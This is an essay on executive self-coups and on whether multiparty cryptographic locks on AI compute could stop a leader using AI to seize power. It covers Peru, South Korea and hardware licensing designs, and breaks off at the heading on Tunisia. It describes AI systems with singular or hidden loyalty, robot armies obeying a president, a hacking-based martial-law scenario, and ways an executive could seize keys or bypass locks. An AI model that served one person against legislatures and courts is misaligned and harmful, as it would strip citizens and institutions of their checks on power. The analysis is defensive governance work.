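# Who could hold the keys to AI compute through an executive self-coup

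## What is a self-coup, and what would keys to AI compute change?

A self-coup is a fast, unlawful seizure of power by a leader who already holds office. The leader closes, suspends or intimidates the institutions that check the leader's power, usually the legislature or the courts, and then governs without them. Political scientists also call it an *autogolpe*, the Spanish term. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, lists Napoleon III in France in 1851, Alberto Fujimori in Peru in 1992 and Kais Saied in Tunisia in 2021 among the leaders who used soldiers to carry one out.

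Some AI researchers worry that self-coups could become much easier, because a leader with obedient AI would need fewer people to carry one out. One possible safeguard is a lock that lets the computers behind the most capable AI run only when several independent parties approve, so that a leader who has just shut the parliament could not use them alone. No such lock has been publicly reported. Few writers have asked who should hold the keys, so the best evidence comes from how past self-coups went.

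### Self-coups, military coups and slow erosion

In a self-coup, the chief executive stays in office and removes the other branches of government from power, whereas in a military coup, officers or other insiders remove the chief executive. In *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) write that soldiers may help with a self-coup but never start one. They also note that a president who acts outside the constitution needs accomplices, while an army can bring down a government by itself.

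Self-coups are harder to distinguish from gradual erosion. Elected leaders can also weaken the checks on their power a little at a time, often legally, through a compliant majority in parliament, a state of emergency or a referendum on a new constitution. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls this executive aggrandizement. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) treats self-coups as rapid moves that overlap with these slower takeovers, and reports that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened. He finds 147 between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 incidents that did not fully meet his criteria, whereas Pion-Berlin and his co-authors find 31 over nearly the same years. Because the counts differ so much, any base rate from this literature deserves some suspicion.

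Writers on AI tend to use the wider sense. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives Venezuela's decades-long slide as his best example of an "executive coup".

The narrow sense of "self-coup" is the useful one for a lock on compute, because a self-coup in that sense happens on a particular day. When troops are outside the legislature and a decree is being broadcast, a keyholder can see that it is time to refuse. A leader who spends ten years filling courts and commissions with allies would presumably fill the keyholders' posts too, and there might never be a clear moment to refuse. Keys held by several parties therefore look like a weak defence against a gradual takeover, even if they can help against a sudden one.

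### Why the leader needs other people

A decree that dissolves a parliament has no effect unless people bar the doors, ignore the court order that follows, and keep paying salaries for a government that has just broken the law. Pion-Berlin and colleagues compared nine attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic, and found that the attempts succeeded when the military supported them and failed when it did not. The leaders who dissolved legislatures in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru had the support of the armed forces. In Indonesia and Gambia, the armed forces would not back the states of emergency their presidents had declared, and both presidents lost office. In Ecuador in 2005, President Gutiérrez tried to retire the entire supreme court. Congress voted to depose him, he refused to leave, and soldiers escorted him out of the palace.

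El Salvador is the exception. President Nayib Bukele walked into the legislature with 50 armed soldiers and police to demand that it approve a loan, and threatened to dissolve it if it refused. The army backed him, but he withdrew the threat a few days later, when the supreme court ruled that he had violated the constitution.

Nine cases is a small sample, and the causation may run both ways. In the AXRP interview, Davidson summarises an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*: soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so they support whoever they expect other soldiers to support. Singh writes about military coups, but if the same holds for self-coups, some armies backed the president because he already looked like the winner.

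Human soldiers are also a less dependable check than the list of failures suggests, since some armies obeyed presidents long before anyone could build obedience into a machine. According to Grewal, the armies that help presidents carry out self-coups tend to be weak and apolitical. A long-neglected force is easy to win over with promotions and a ministry. Its officers have also learned to defer to civilians, and may see refusal as meddling in politics. Armies with a more political past were more willing to refuse in Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil.

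Civilian officials matter too, though their influence is slower. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it governed. The regime had taken power by force, but it still needed other people's cooperation to run the country.

### What loyal AI would remove

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can stall, leak or refuse. AI that could do those jobs and answered to one person would end that reliance. The report calls this obedience to one person "singular loyalty". It also warns of AI with a hidden loyalty, most likely to an executive of the company that built it, and of a few people having exclusive access to the strongest systems for planning, persuasion or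 hacking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues that dictators need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would stop needing it if AI under their command performed the state's key functions.

A democracy could build such an army without anyone quite deciding to. In an illustration from Forethought, tension with a rival power is rising, and officials hurriedly buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some unlawful orders.

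In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that American soldiers today are strongly attached to the Constitution, but that its text has no provision for a robot army. He is not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid robots that simply obey the president. He also thinks a self-coup might need only a tenth of the robots to be loyal to the president, if the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

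The scenario in the report that looks most like a classic self-coup relies on hacking rather than on robots loyal to the president. A government has centralised AI development on national security grounds, and a small group that includes the president keeps the most advanced hacking abilities to itself. Meanwhile, the military has been replacing soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks a wide range of military systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. He then disbands the legislature and declares himself sole leader. To do this, he needs a powerful AI model and the computers to run it before the coup begins.

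If engineers can make a robot obey a president, they can perhaps make it obey the law instead, and such a robot would be harder to recruit than the deferential officers Grewal describes. Forethought recommends this, but its three authors admit that they do not know how to write a good rule for what the machine should do when the president and the courts each claim that the law is on their side. A head of state would strongly influence how that rule is written. The disagreement is about who sets the defaults and when, and the history of self-coups does not settle it.

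### How far the state had deployed AI by late 2026

The main doubt about these scenarios is that AI systems do not yet staff the state. Forethought acknowledges that all three dangers depend on AI much more capable than that of April 2025, and that both kinds of loyalty also depend on wide deployment in governments and militaries. The caveat about capability weakens with each generation of models. The extent of deployment is easier to check, at least for the United States Department of Defense.

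The department opened a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI tools for back-office work and other tasks. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported in September, citing an official, that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. The same official said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI of any kind at the start of the second Trump administration. Staff had also built 100,000 agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher count from another official, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

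The models come from several companies. Google's Gemini was on the Pentagon's GenAI platform before OpenAI's ChatGPT, which was added in August for work with controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). The department intends to extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks.

These figures count people who use AI at their desks, and those people can still refuse an order. The figures cover only one department of one government and leave out armed autonomous systems, which matter most to the argument. On this evidence, the state still needs its soldiers and officials, but that may not last, since the number of users rose twentyfold in under two years.

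In a remark relevant to the remedy, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, told the same conference that the department lacked the computing capacity for everything people wanted to do with AI. He said, "Capacity for compute is going to be difficult for us to overcome."

### Compute that needs several signatures

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can deny other people access to them. Large clusters are easy to notice because they use so much electricity, and a handful of firms dominate the supply chain.

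Their paper is an early statement of what they call multiparty control. Engineers would modify the chips, or the software on them, so that a large training run, or a large job that uses a finished model, starts only after every designated party has signed it cryptographically. Each party would in effect have a veto. The nearest precedent they offer is the permissive action link, a device on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorised person to unlock.

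A keyholder is a person or body whose cryptographic approval counts towards running or stopping the compute. The threshold is the number of keyholders who must sign before an instruction takes effect. Sastry and his co-authors describe the strictest threshold, which requires every keyholder to sign, but cryptography also allows lower ones.

The simplest example is secret sharing, which splits a key among several people. Suppose five people guard a key that any three of them can rebuild, and let the key be the number 7. The person who sets up the scheme picks a curve that equals 7 at x = 0, say 7 + 2x + x², and gives each keyholder one point on it. The five shares are the curve's values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42.

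Three points fix a curve of this type completely. The first three holders recover the key by computing 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22, which is 7, and any other three can do the same with different multipliers. The first two alone have 30 − 45 plus a number they do not know, so the key could still be anything, depending on the missing share. (Ordinary whole numbers do leak a small hint, about whether the key is odd or even. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, and then two shares reveal nothing at all.)

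With secret sharing, once three holders have rebuilt the key, the whole key exists in one place, and whoever controls that place has it. The multisignature protocols that Sastry and colleagues have in mind avoid this problem because each party signs with its own key and nobody assembles a master key. The threshold for how many holders must take part works the same way in both methods.

The 2024 paper presents multiparty control as a speculative idea that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify, and describes this whole family of mechanisms as unproven. Keyholders would need to know enough about a computing job to judge it, but the details may be secret. The most serious objection is that although multiparty control stops one actor from acting alone, it could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" that holds a veto.

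Requiring fewer signatures reduces that last problem. If all five holders must sign, any one of them can block everything, but if three signatures are enough, blocking takes three refusals. Any three holders acting together could still withhold a country's AI until their demands were met, and a president who wanted to remove the lock would have some justification for saying so.

Keys to AI compute have two further limits as a safeguard against a self-coup. First, Sastry and colleagues suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body as holders, because they want someone competent to assess a risky training run. But a regulator usually answers to the executive, which is a serious weakness when the danger is the president rather than a reckless company. Second, controls on large clusters do not reliably extend to small amounts of hardware, and Sastry and colleagues expect specialised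 military AI to need other measures. In the martial-law scenario, a lock might deny the president the model that does the hacking, but it would not stop robots that carry their own chips. Forethought proposes separate, hard-coded off-switches under human control for those robots.

### Two tests for a keyholder

Suppose the lock works as designed and covers the compute a president would need, and he moves against the legislature tonight. The value of each key then depends on two things.

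During a self-coup, a key can be taken or silenced. A taken key is one the executive can use, because his people have coerced the holder, stolen the device or appointed someone new to the post that carries it. A silenced key is one nobody can use, because the holder is detained, cut off or dead.

A president can silence a key without taking it, or take it without silencing it. If he jails a judge who refuses to give up the passphrase, the judge's key is silenced, but the president can't use it. If he dismisses a regulator whose key goes with the job, he takes the key by appointing a successor who will use it for him. Under a lock that needs three of five approvals to run, three taken keys give him the compute, while three silenced keys deny it both to him and to a legislature that is trying to reassemble. Under a lock that runs until enough holders order a halt, silenced keys would instead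 help keep the compute running. Protecting a key against one of these failures can also make the other more likely. A key in a vault abroad is hard to seize but slow to use, while a key in a legislator's pocket can be used immediately by the legislator or by whoever arrests them.

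## What does a compute lock do when its keyholders are silenced?

If the keyholders are silenced, for example by arrest, a consent lock eventually stops the compute, because the chips run only while enough keyholders keep renewing their approval. A stop switch leaves the compute running, since the chips halt only when enough keyholders order them to.

Engineers have worked out the consent lock in some detail, but they had smuggled chips and arms treaties in mind. We therefore have to infer from the mechanism how their designs would behave in a self-coup.

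### How a renewal works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks into every AI chip. Each block does some small job that the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and does it only while its "usage allowance" is above zero. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on. A renewal then goes like this:

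1. The block generates a long random number and sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authorisers approve, they sign a licence that is valid only for that number. Nobody can use an old licence twice, because the next request carries a different number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. Every operation takes one off the allowance. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip is useless until a new licence arrives.

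Petrie leaves open who the authorisers should be, but suggests that several independent parties should have to cooperate to sign. Suppose a licence needs signatures from five of seven keyholders, and the executive's soldiers detain three of them. Even if he frightens the other four into signing, he is one signature short. The data centre will stop when its current licence runs out unless he gets the cooperation, or at least the key, of one of the detainees.

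The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip restarts. A technician who cut the power for a minute could end a licence early, and the executive would need five signatures for a new one.

### Why a stop order may not arrive

Petrie chose expiry because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for a related scheme, flexHEG, in which a small supervising processor shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. They call expiry the only reliable remote off-switch because the owner controls what information reaches the device and can block a stop order. The two papers are not independent, since Petrie worked on both, but their argument is hard to fault.

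In a self-coup, the executive's soldiers may be inside the data centre, whose location is probably no secret. They can block a stop order by unplugging a cable, but they cannot produce a valid renewal that way.

A halt order can also go to people instead of chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat shutting down a whole facility as the last resort and point out that its operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. That may be enough for a treaty inspector who has the operator's cooperation, but after a self-coup somebody would have to get past the guards to reach the switch.

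If the executive silences or takes enough keys to matter, the four combinations come out as follows.

| | Consent lock | Stop switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Silenced keys** | Compute halts when the current licence expires | Compute keeps running, because too few holders can order a halt |
| **Taken keys** | Compute keeps running, because the executive signs the renewals | Compute keeps running, because the executive withholds the halt order |

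The two designs can be compared fairly if any three of the seven holders can stop the compute under either one. The consent lock would then require five approvals to keep the compute running, and the stop switch would require three orders to halt it. To keep it running, the executive must take five keys under the consent lock, but under the stop switch he only has to prevent five holders from ordering a halt, which he can do by detaining them.

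Neither design helps once the executive has taken the five keys, and a consent lock then also lets him cut off his opponents' compute. Petrie and colleagues note that an authority can use licences against a particular device or owner. He could renew his own ministries' licences and let those of a newspaper or a rebellious province expire. With only three keys, he could still refuse licences to everyone else, but he could not run anything himself.

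A lock could combine a stop order with an expiring licence. Keyholders who were free and could reach the data centre would order an immediate halt, which would shorten the time the executive could use the compute. If they were detained and the order didn't get through, little would be lost because the licence would still expire.

### How long the executive has

The renewal interval, L, is how long one approval lasts. An executive who acts just after a renewal has the full L before the chips stop. One who acts at a random moment has L/2 on average.

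If licences last 24 hours, an executive who silences the keyholders can keep using the compute for at most 24 hours, and for 12 on average. If they last 30 days, he has at most 30 days, and 15 on average. The maximum is the safer number to plan around, because he can find out when the licences renew and act just after a renewal. The average applies when events force him to act at a time he didn't choose, for example when a court rules against him sooner than he expected.

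These figures assume that the keyholders renew at the last moment. A careful operator would want the next licence early, which gives the executive more time. If each licence lasts L and a fresh one replaces it every R, the time left is between L − R and L, and averages L − R/2. A seven-day licence that the holders replace every day leaves him at least six days.

Most of the intervals in the literature are far too long to guard against a self-coup. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses three months as its example. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that early versions might use one month, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly, and that later ones could use longer intervals. With a three-month interval, an executive could keep using the chips for up to 90 days after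 the keyholders were silenced, and for 45 days on average. That may be fine for a treaty between states that watch each other for years, but a self-coup could be over long before the chips stopped.

The security blocks come closer, with Petrie working with licences that last about a day. Elsewhere, Petrie recommends a validity of "days", so that a network failure doesn't shut everything down before someone can restore the connection or bring in licences on a storage device. Shorter intervals also burden operators, especially those who keep their chips off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving these operators a one-way link that carries licences in but no data out.

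So far, L has meant calendar time, but some designs measure usage instead. An earlier proposal, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), gives the example of a licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last just under a week of continuous use on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. An idle chip uses up none of its licence. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save up usage time, and Petrie (2024) warns that owners could stockpile unused licences. The suggested remedy is to make owners show that they have used their last licences before they get new ones.

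A president preparing a self-coup may have months to save up unused licences. For the lock's L to be dependable, each licence should expire at a set time by a secure clock, whether or not anyone has used the chip.

### What the lock costs in ordinary times

A lock that stops the compute when its keyholders are in prison will also stop it when they are unreachable for ordinary reasons, such as illness or a lost phone.

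If seven holders must renew every day, and each is reachable on 99% of days independently of the others, all seven are reachable on 0.99⁷, or 93.2%, of days. A lock that needs every signature therefore fails on about 6.8% of days, or 25 days a year.

If five of the seven signatures are enough, renewal fails only when at least three holders are unreachable on the same day. There are 35 ways to choose three holders, so the chance of exactly three absences is 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴, or about 0.003%. Four or more absences add almost nothing to this chance.

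| Threshold | Share of days on which renewal fails | How often that is | Silenced keys that stop the compute | Keys the executive must take to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 6.8% | 25 days a year | 1 | 7 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.2% | One day in 16 months | 2 | 6 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.003% | One day in 80 years | 3 | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.00003% | One day in 8,000 years | 4 | 4 |

Requiring five signatures instead of seven prevents nearly all accidental stoppages, but it also means the executive has to take only five keys. Requiring four reduces that to four keys, with almost no further gain in reliability.

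The 80-year figure is unreliable because the holders' absences are not really independent. A network fault that cut off all seven on one day in a thousand would cause about thirty times as many failures as their separate absences do. Choosing holders with different phone networks, time zones and employers would reduce this risk, as would a way to deliver signatures by hand.

Allowing some slack can also make the lock more reliable. Suppose each licence lasts 48 hours, the holders start to renew it after 24, and a signature from the first day still counts on the second. A holder then blocks renewal only if they are unreachable two days in a row. Even with all seven signatures required, renewal fails only about 0.07% of the time, if one day's absence doesn't make the next more likely. But once the holders are silenced, the executive keeps the compute for between 24 and 48 hours instead of between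 zero and 24. That might be a good trade if the holders are hard to coerce but also hard to reach.

In ordinary times, compute can be lost through an accident or because a keyholder refuses to sign in order to extract something. Aarne and Petrie worry about such refusals in the treaty setting, where one state could threaten to let every chip lock down. They propose requiring every approver's signature for new rules, but letting a smaller group, perhaps a majority or even a single approver, extend the rules already in force. That is sensible between rival states, but letting one signature extend the licence would be a disaster in a self-coup, because the executive would need to seize only one key.

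A gentler remedy is to let chips keep some functions after their licence expires. Petrie and colleagues call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. Small clusters would keep working, and so might any model that the authorities had previously approved as safe. Hospitals and businesses could carry on through a failed renewal.

The executive could carry on too, if the baseline let him run the models he needed. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips serving finished models might operate under the baseline permanently, with only developers applying for full licences. Such a lock would control the training of new models, the focus of most of this literature. But a leader who wants AI to replace disobedient officials needs to run a finished model, which this lock would allow. A lock against self-coups has to cover the running of powerful models as well, which means that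 more of the economy stops when a renewal fails.

### How much of the hardware exists

No complete lock is publicly known, but some of the parts exist.

The quickest route to a compute lock is firmware, the low-level software built into a device. In the 2024 design, the chip checks for an unused licence when it starts up, counts its clock cycles, and halts when it reaches the licensed limit. Petrie thought a robust version might take six months to develop and could be in chips within a year. Nvidia's documentation suggested its H100 chip already had the necessary security features. The paper also mentions requiring signatures from two-thirds of a group of regulators to protect against a stolen key.

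Two years later, the field had made little progress. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing fall under "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Cryptographic control by several parties gets the lowest rating, "speculative". Ansari's open questions about it include what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond, which a self-coup would test.

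| Mechanism | State in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Cloud company suspends a customer's access | In use |
| Paid activation of features on a chip already sold | In use on some Intel processors |
| Licensing through a firmware update | Design on paper, with some of the security features already on chips |
| Thousands of security blocks in each chip | Design on paper |
| FlexHEG supervising processor in a sealed enclosure | Early research |
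| Several keyholders who must approve a job | Speculative, no prototype |

The Intel example in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) shows that a manufacturer can sell chips whose functions depend on a later digital permission, although in that case a single company grants the permission for commercial reasons. The same paper rates firmware licensing as easy to introduce but weak against tampering, and flexHEGs as hard to introduce but strong against tampering.

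A cloud company could perhaps build a crude compute lock now by having its scheduling software start a job only after five outside parties had signed. But the company's own administrators could switch off that check, so the executive could coerce them and ignore the keyholders.

The security blocks would take up little of the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Time is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to their leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development. If a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, its unlocked chips would reach that point between about September 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting existing machines could be faster, taking perhaps two to four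 years if it went smoothly.

Papers from the summer of 2026 don't change this assessment much. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals that engineers couldn't yet build, and favours slowing chips down over stopping them. *Resourced Authority* (2026) is closer to the lock in question, but it only sketches a signed licence with a budget and an expiry date, and suggests that a threshold of representatives might hold the signing key.

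American politics is moving away from an off-switch, and even the members of Congress who want tighter chip controls felt they had to promise that they weren't asking for one. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify where their advanced chips are, to keep them from reaching foreign adversaries. In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, which supports the legislation, says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nothing in the Act may be construed as requiring one. The paper also quotes Nvidia's position, which is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, the bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill that July.

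### Breaking the lock instead of the keyholders

An executive who can't get five signatures may attack the hardware instead. Petrie designs mainly against a well-funded private group that works in secret, and treats a government that openly tries to unlock its chips as the harder case. A leader who has just carried out a self-coup falls into that second category.

A lock against a self-coup has to resist tampering, because someone who has openly closed parliament won't mind leaving evidence of having tampered with it. Ansari argues that governance hardware needn't be tamper-proof, but that argument is about treaties, which can work if inspectors can find such evidence. More encouragingly, Ansari also points out that physical attacks on individual chips are slow and don't scale well to thousands of them, and the lock may only have to hold while the outcome is in doubt.

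The executive might also bypass the keyholders. In the firmware design, a chip accepts any new firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, so a government that could force the manufacturer to sign a version without the lock would not need the keyholders. Petrie's later design avoids this by hardwiring the keys that check licences into the chip's circuit. But losing every signing key would then disable the chips permanently, so he recommends keeping backups in several places, which gives the executive more copies to seize.

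FlexHEG has a similar weak point, because its keyholders can sign updates that change who the keyholders are. This lets them replace a holder who dies, but it would also let an executive who briefly controlled five of the seven keys remove all seven holders and appoint himself. Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, so the designers could require more signatures to change the keyholders than to approve a renewal, or add a long delay before such a change takes effect.

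### What no lock reaches

The largest gap is the hardware that already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites. Engineers might add a lock to some of these chips through firmware, but they would have to find the chips and get their owners' cooperation.

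The scheme is especially hard to apply to data centres that a government owns. The government could exempt its military and intelligence data centres on grounds of secrecy, and an executive would be most likely to use those.

Locks would also not cover AI that runs on local devices. Aarne and Petrie want enforcement only on specialised AI chips and never on personal devices, which protects citizens from the keyholders. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. Laptops, phones and robots with their own processors would keep working after every licence in the country had expired. These devices will be able to do more over time because, as Ansari points out, better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability.

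The same problem arises if someone copies a powerful model from locked chips to unlocked ones. FlexHEG's designers hope to prevent this by encrypting the model so that only approved devices can run it. That protection would have to be in place before the crisis.

No lock can undo work that the chips finished before the licence expired. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their devices can detect little about what happens to results that have left the chip. If a model has already found a way into the army's communications, the executive keeps that access when the model stops. In Forethought's martial-law scenario, the hacking comes at the start, and an executive who began just after a renewal might finish it before the licence expired, even if licences lasted only 24 hours. He could also do much of it in the weeks before, under licences that the keyholders signed because they had no reason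 to refuse. Expiry would still interrupt work that has to go on every day, such as doing the jobs of officials who have walked out.

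## What happened to legislatures and courts in Peru, Tunisia and South Korea?

Soldiers kept Peru's lawmakers out of Congress in 1992 and shut Tunisia's parliament in 2021, and both presidents went on to rule for years. In South Korea in December 2024, lawmakers got past the soldiers and voted against martial law within three hours of the president declaring it. A legislator's key to AI compute would probably have been much more useful in South Korea than in Peru or Tunisia. Political scientists disagree widely about which outcome is the usual one.

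### How often self-coups succeed

John Chin and Joe Wright, two of the political scientists behind the Colpus dataset of coups, count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. They reported in Asia Times, shortly after the South Korean attempt, that more than four in five succeeded, compared with half of traditional coups. Pion-Berlin and colleagues find a much lower success rate in democracies with a president, where two of seven attempts succeeded. In their data, both attempts in parliamentary democracies succeeded, as did 18 of 21 under dictatorships.

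These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups count different events. Pion-Berlin and his co-authors count only cases that involve coercion, or the threat of it, against another branch of government. In around 40% of the attempts in Chin and Wright's data, the leader explicitly aims to undermine elections or keep the winners out of office. Only a quarter of the attempts involve an emergency declaration, and about one leader in five suspends or annuls the constitution.

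If more than four in five of the 46 cases succeeded, at most nine failed, and Pion-Berlin and his co-authors already count five failures among their seven presidential cases. So the two groups probably disagree mainly about the number of successes. A broad definition includes quieter power grabs that nobody managed to reverse.

Other researchers define self-coups differently. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts only leaders who stayed in office beyond their original term by extra-constitutional means, and finds that 64 of 83 attempts (77%) succeeded. This definition excludes the closure of Peru's Congress in April 1992. Zhu dates Peru's case from the 1993 constitution, which let the president run again. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, use a broader definition that includes slow expansions of power as well as sudden ones.

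| Researchers | What they count | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Coercion by a chief executive against another branch | 1951–2021 | 31 |
| Chin and Wright | Illegal moves by elected leaders to stay in office or gain power | 1945–2024 | 46 |
| Zhu | Extra-constitutional extensions of a leader's time in office | 1945–2023 | 83 |
| Goldsmith | Rapid, illegitimate moves by sitting leaders to keep or extend power | 1950–2022 | 147, plus 90 that fell short of the criteria |
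| Baturo and Tolstrup | Any expansion of power by a sitting leader, fast or slow | 1918–2019 | 495 |

Another estimate is 148 self-coup attempts between 1946 and early 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. The total is almost the same as Goldsmith's, but this may be a coincidence. Goldsmith built his list by merging eight datasets and adding his own research.

The smallest count may also be too low. Pion-Berlin and his co-authors took their 31 cases from the University of Illinois Cline Center's registry of 943 coups of all kinds. The registry now has 1,161 events, according to the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, partly because it covers more years. But an update in February 2026 added 67 events, 47 of which the researchers found by checking the Colpus dataset, according to the version notes at the Illinois Data Bank.

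None of these figures measures how often an elected leader succeeds in using force to shut a legislature or a court, which is the event a compute lock is meant to guard against. Pion-Berlin and his co-authors come closest, with four successes in nine democratic cases, but their discussion of the individual cases names only three in which the president closed another branch. A success rate anywhere from a third to four-fifths seems defensible.

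The trend in self-coups is clearer than their rate. A third of the attempts by elected leaders since 1946 came in the decade before Chin and Wright wrote, and self-coups have ended more democracies since the early 1990s than ordinary coups have. The damage also seems to last. Zhu finds that a country's score on a standard measure of democracy drops after an ordinary coup but typically recovers within two years. When a leader unlawfully extends their own rule, the score stays down over the same period.

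### Do soldiers decide the outcome?

The political scientist Gretchen Helmke has argued that presidents weigh the risk that the branch they attack will punish them, since a court can rule the move unconstitutional and a legislature can impeach. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reply that an army that backs the president can make any such ruling or vote worthless. If Helmke is right, the legislature and the courts have some power of their own, and a key to AI compute could add to it. If the army decides the outcome, a key helps only by denying the president something that soldiers can't give him.

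Pion-Berlin and his co-authors apply their argument to the United States, classing the storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as a self-coup attempt by Donald Trump. In their account, the generals had begun to refuse months earlier. In June 2020, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, walked with Trump through a square that the authorities had just forcibly cleared of peaceful protesters. Milley later apologised publicly without White House approval and began to signal that the president should leave the military out of his plans. Six days after the Capitol attack, the Joint Chiefs told the forces in a memorandum that disrupting the constitutional process was illegal.

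Even so, help was slow to reach Congress. Officials in Washington asked for the National Guard but could not get permission from the Defense Department or the White House, while the president watched events on television. Congress depended on the executive for protection, which the executive could withhold by doing nothing. A compute lock would have the same flaw if any step towards a halt needed the president's approval.

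South Korea is harder to fit into the scholarly view that a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security forces. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, accepts that view but points out that President Yoon Suk Yeol had such support, with loyalists in crucial commands. It attributes his failure to the speed and unity of the resistance from opposition parties and civil society. Chin and Wright likewise think that open military support helps but isn't always decisive, and that most attempts fail when military and party elites defect.

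The theory may still be right if "the military" includes the soldiers sent to parliament as well as their commanders. Yoon had enough support from commanders to get troops there, but the troops did not use the force needed to keep lawmakers out.

### Peru, April 1992

President Alberto Fujimori's party had few seats in Peru's Congress. Pion-Berlin and colleagues think he could still have passed laws by building coalitions, but he was not inclined to. In 1992 he demanded that Congress approve decrees giving him extraordinary powers to fight terrorism, and Congress resisted.

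On 5 April Fujimori dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and began to rule by decree. The army surrounded the Congress building with tanks, and lawmakers could not get in. By suspending the constitution, Fujimori also claimed to be free of the law a court would have used to judge him.

The trigger was that Congress had withheld an approval the president wanted, which is what a consent lock would rely on keyholders to do. El Salvador's president likewise marched into the legislature in 2020 after a delay in approving a loan. A keyholder who refuses to sign may therefore provoke a confrontation, and the lock has to withstand what the president does next.

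Peru regained a legislature, but a pliant one. Zhu recounts that the 1993 constitution allowed Fujimori to seek a second term, which he won in 1995. His allies in Congress then passed a law of "authentic interpretation" that let him run a third time, in 2000. He won again, but his government collapsed that year amid scandals over corruption and human rights, and he fled to Japan.

This sequence is common enough to have shaped one definition of a self-coup. The political scientist Maxwell Cameron, whom Zhu quotes, describes an executive who dissolves congress and rules by decree until new elections and a referendum can ratify a system with a stronger executive. The closure is meant to be temporary. An office-bound key, which passes to whoever next fills the post, would have been unusable while Congress was closed. Once the new members took their seats, some of those keys would have passed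 to Fujimori's allies, and he could have obtained the approvals he wanted from a legislature that appeared legitimate. A lock that replaced its keyholders through ordinary elections would have had no obvious way to reject the new ones.

Peru also shows that self-coups in the same country can end differently. President Pedro Castillo attempted one on 7 December 2022, but it failed, and he was removed by impeachment that month. His failure makes it hard to explain the success of the 1992 self-coup by permanent features of Peru.

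### Tunisia, from July 2021

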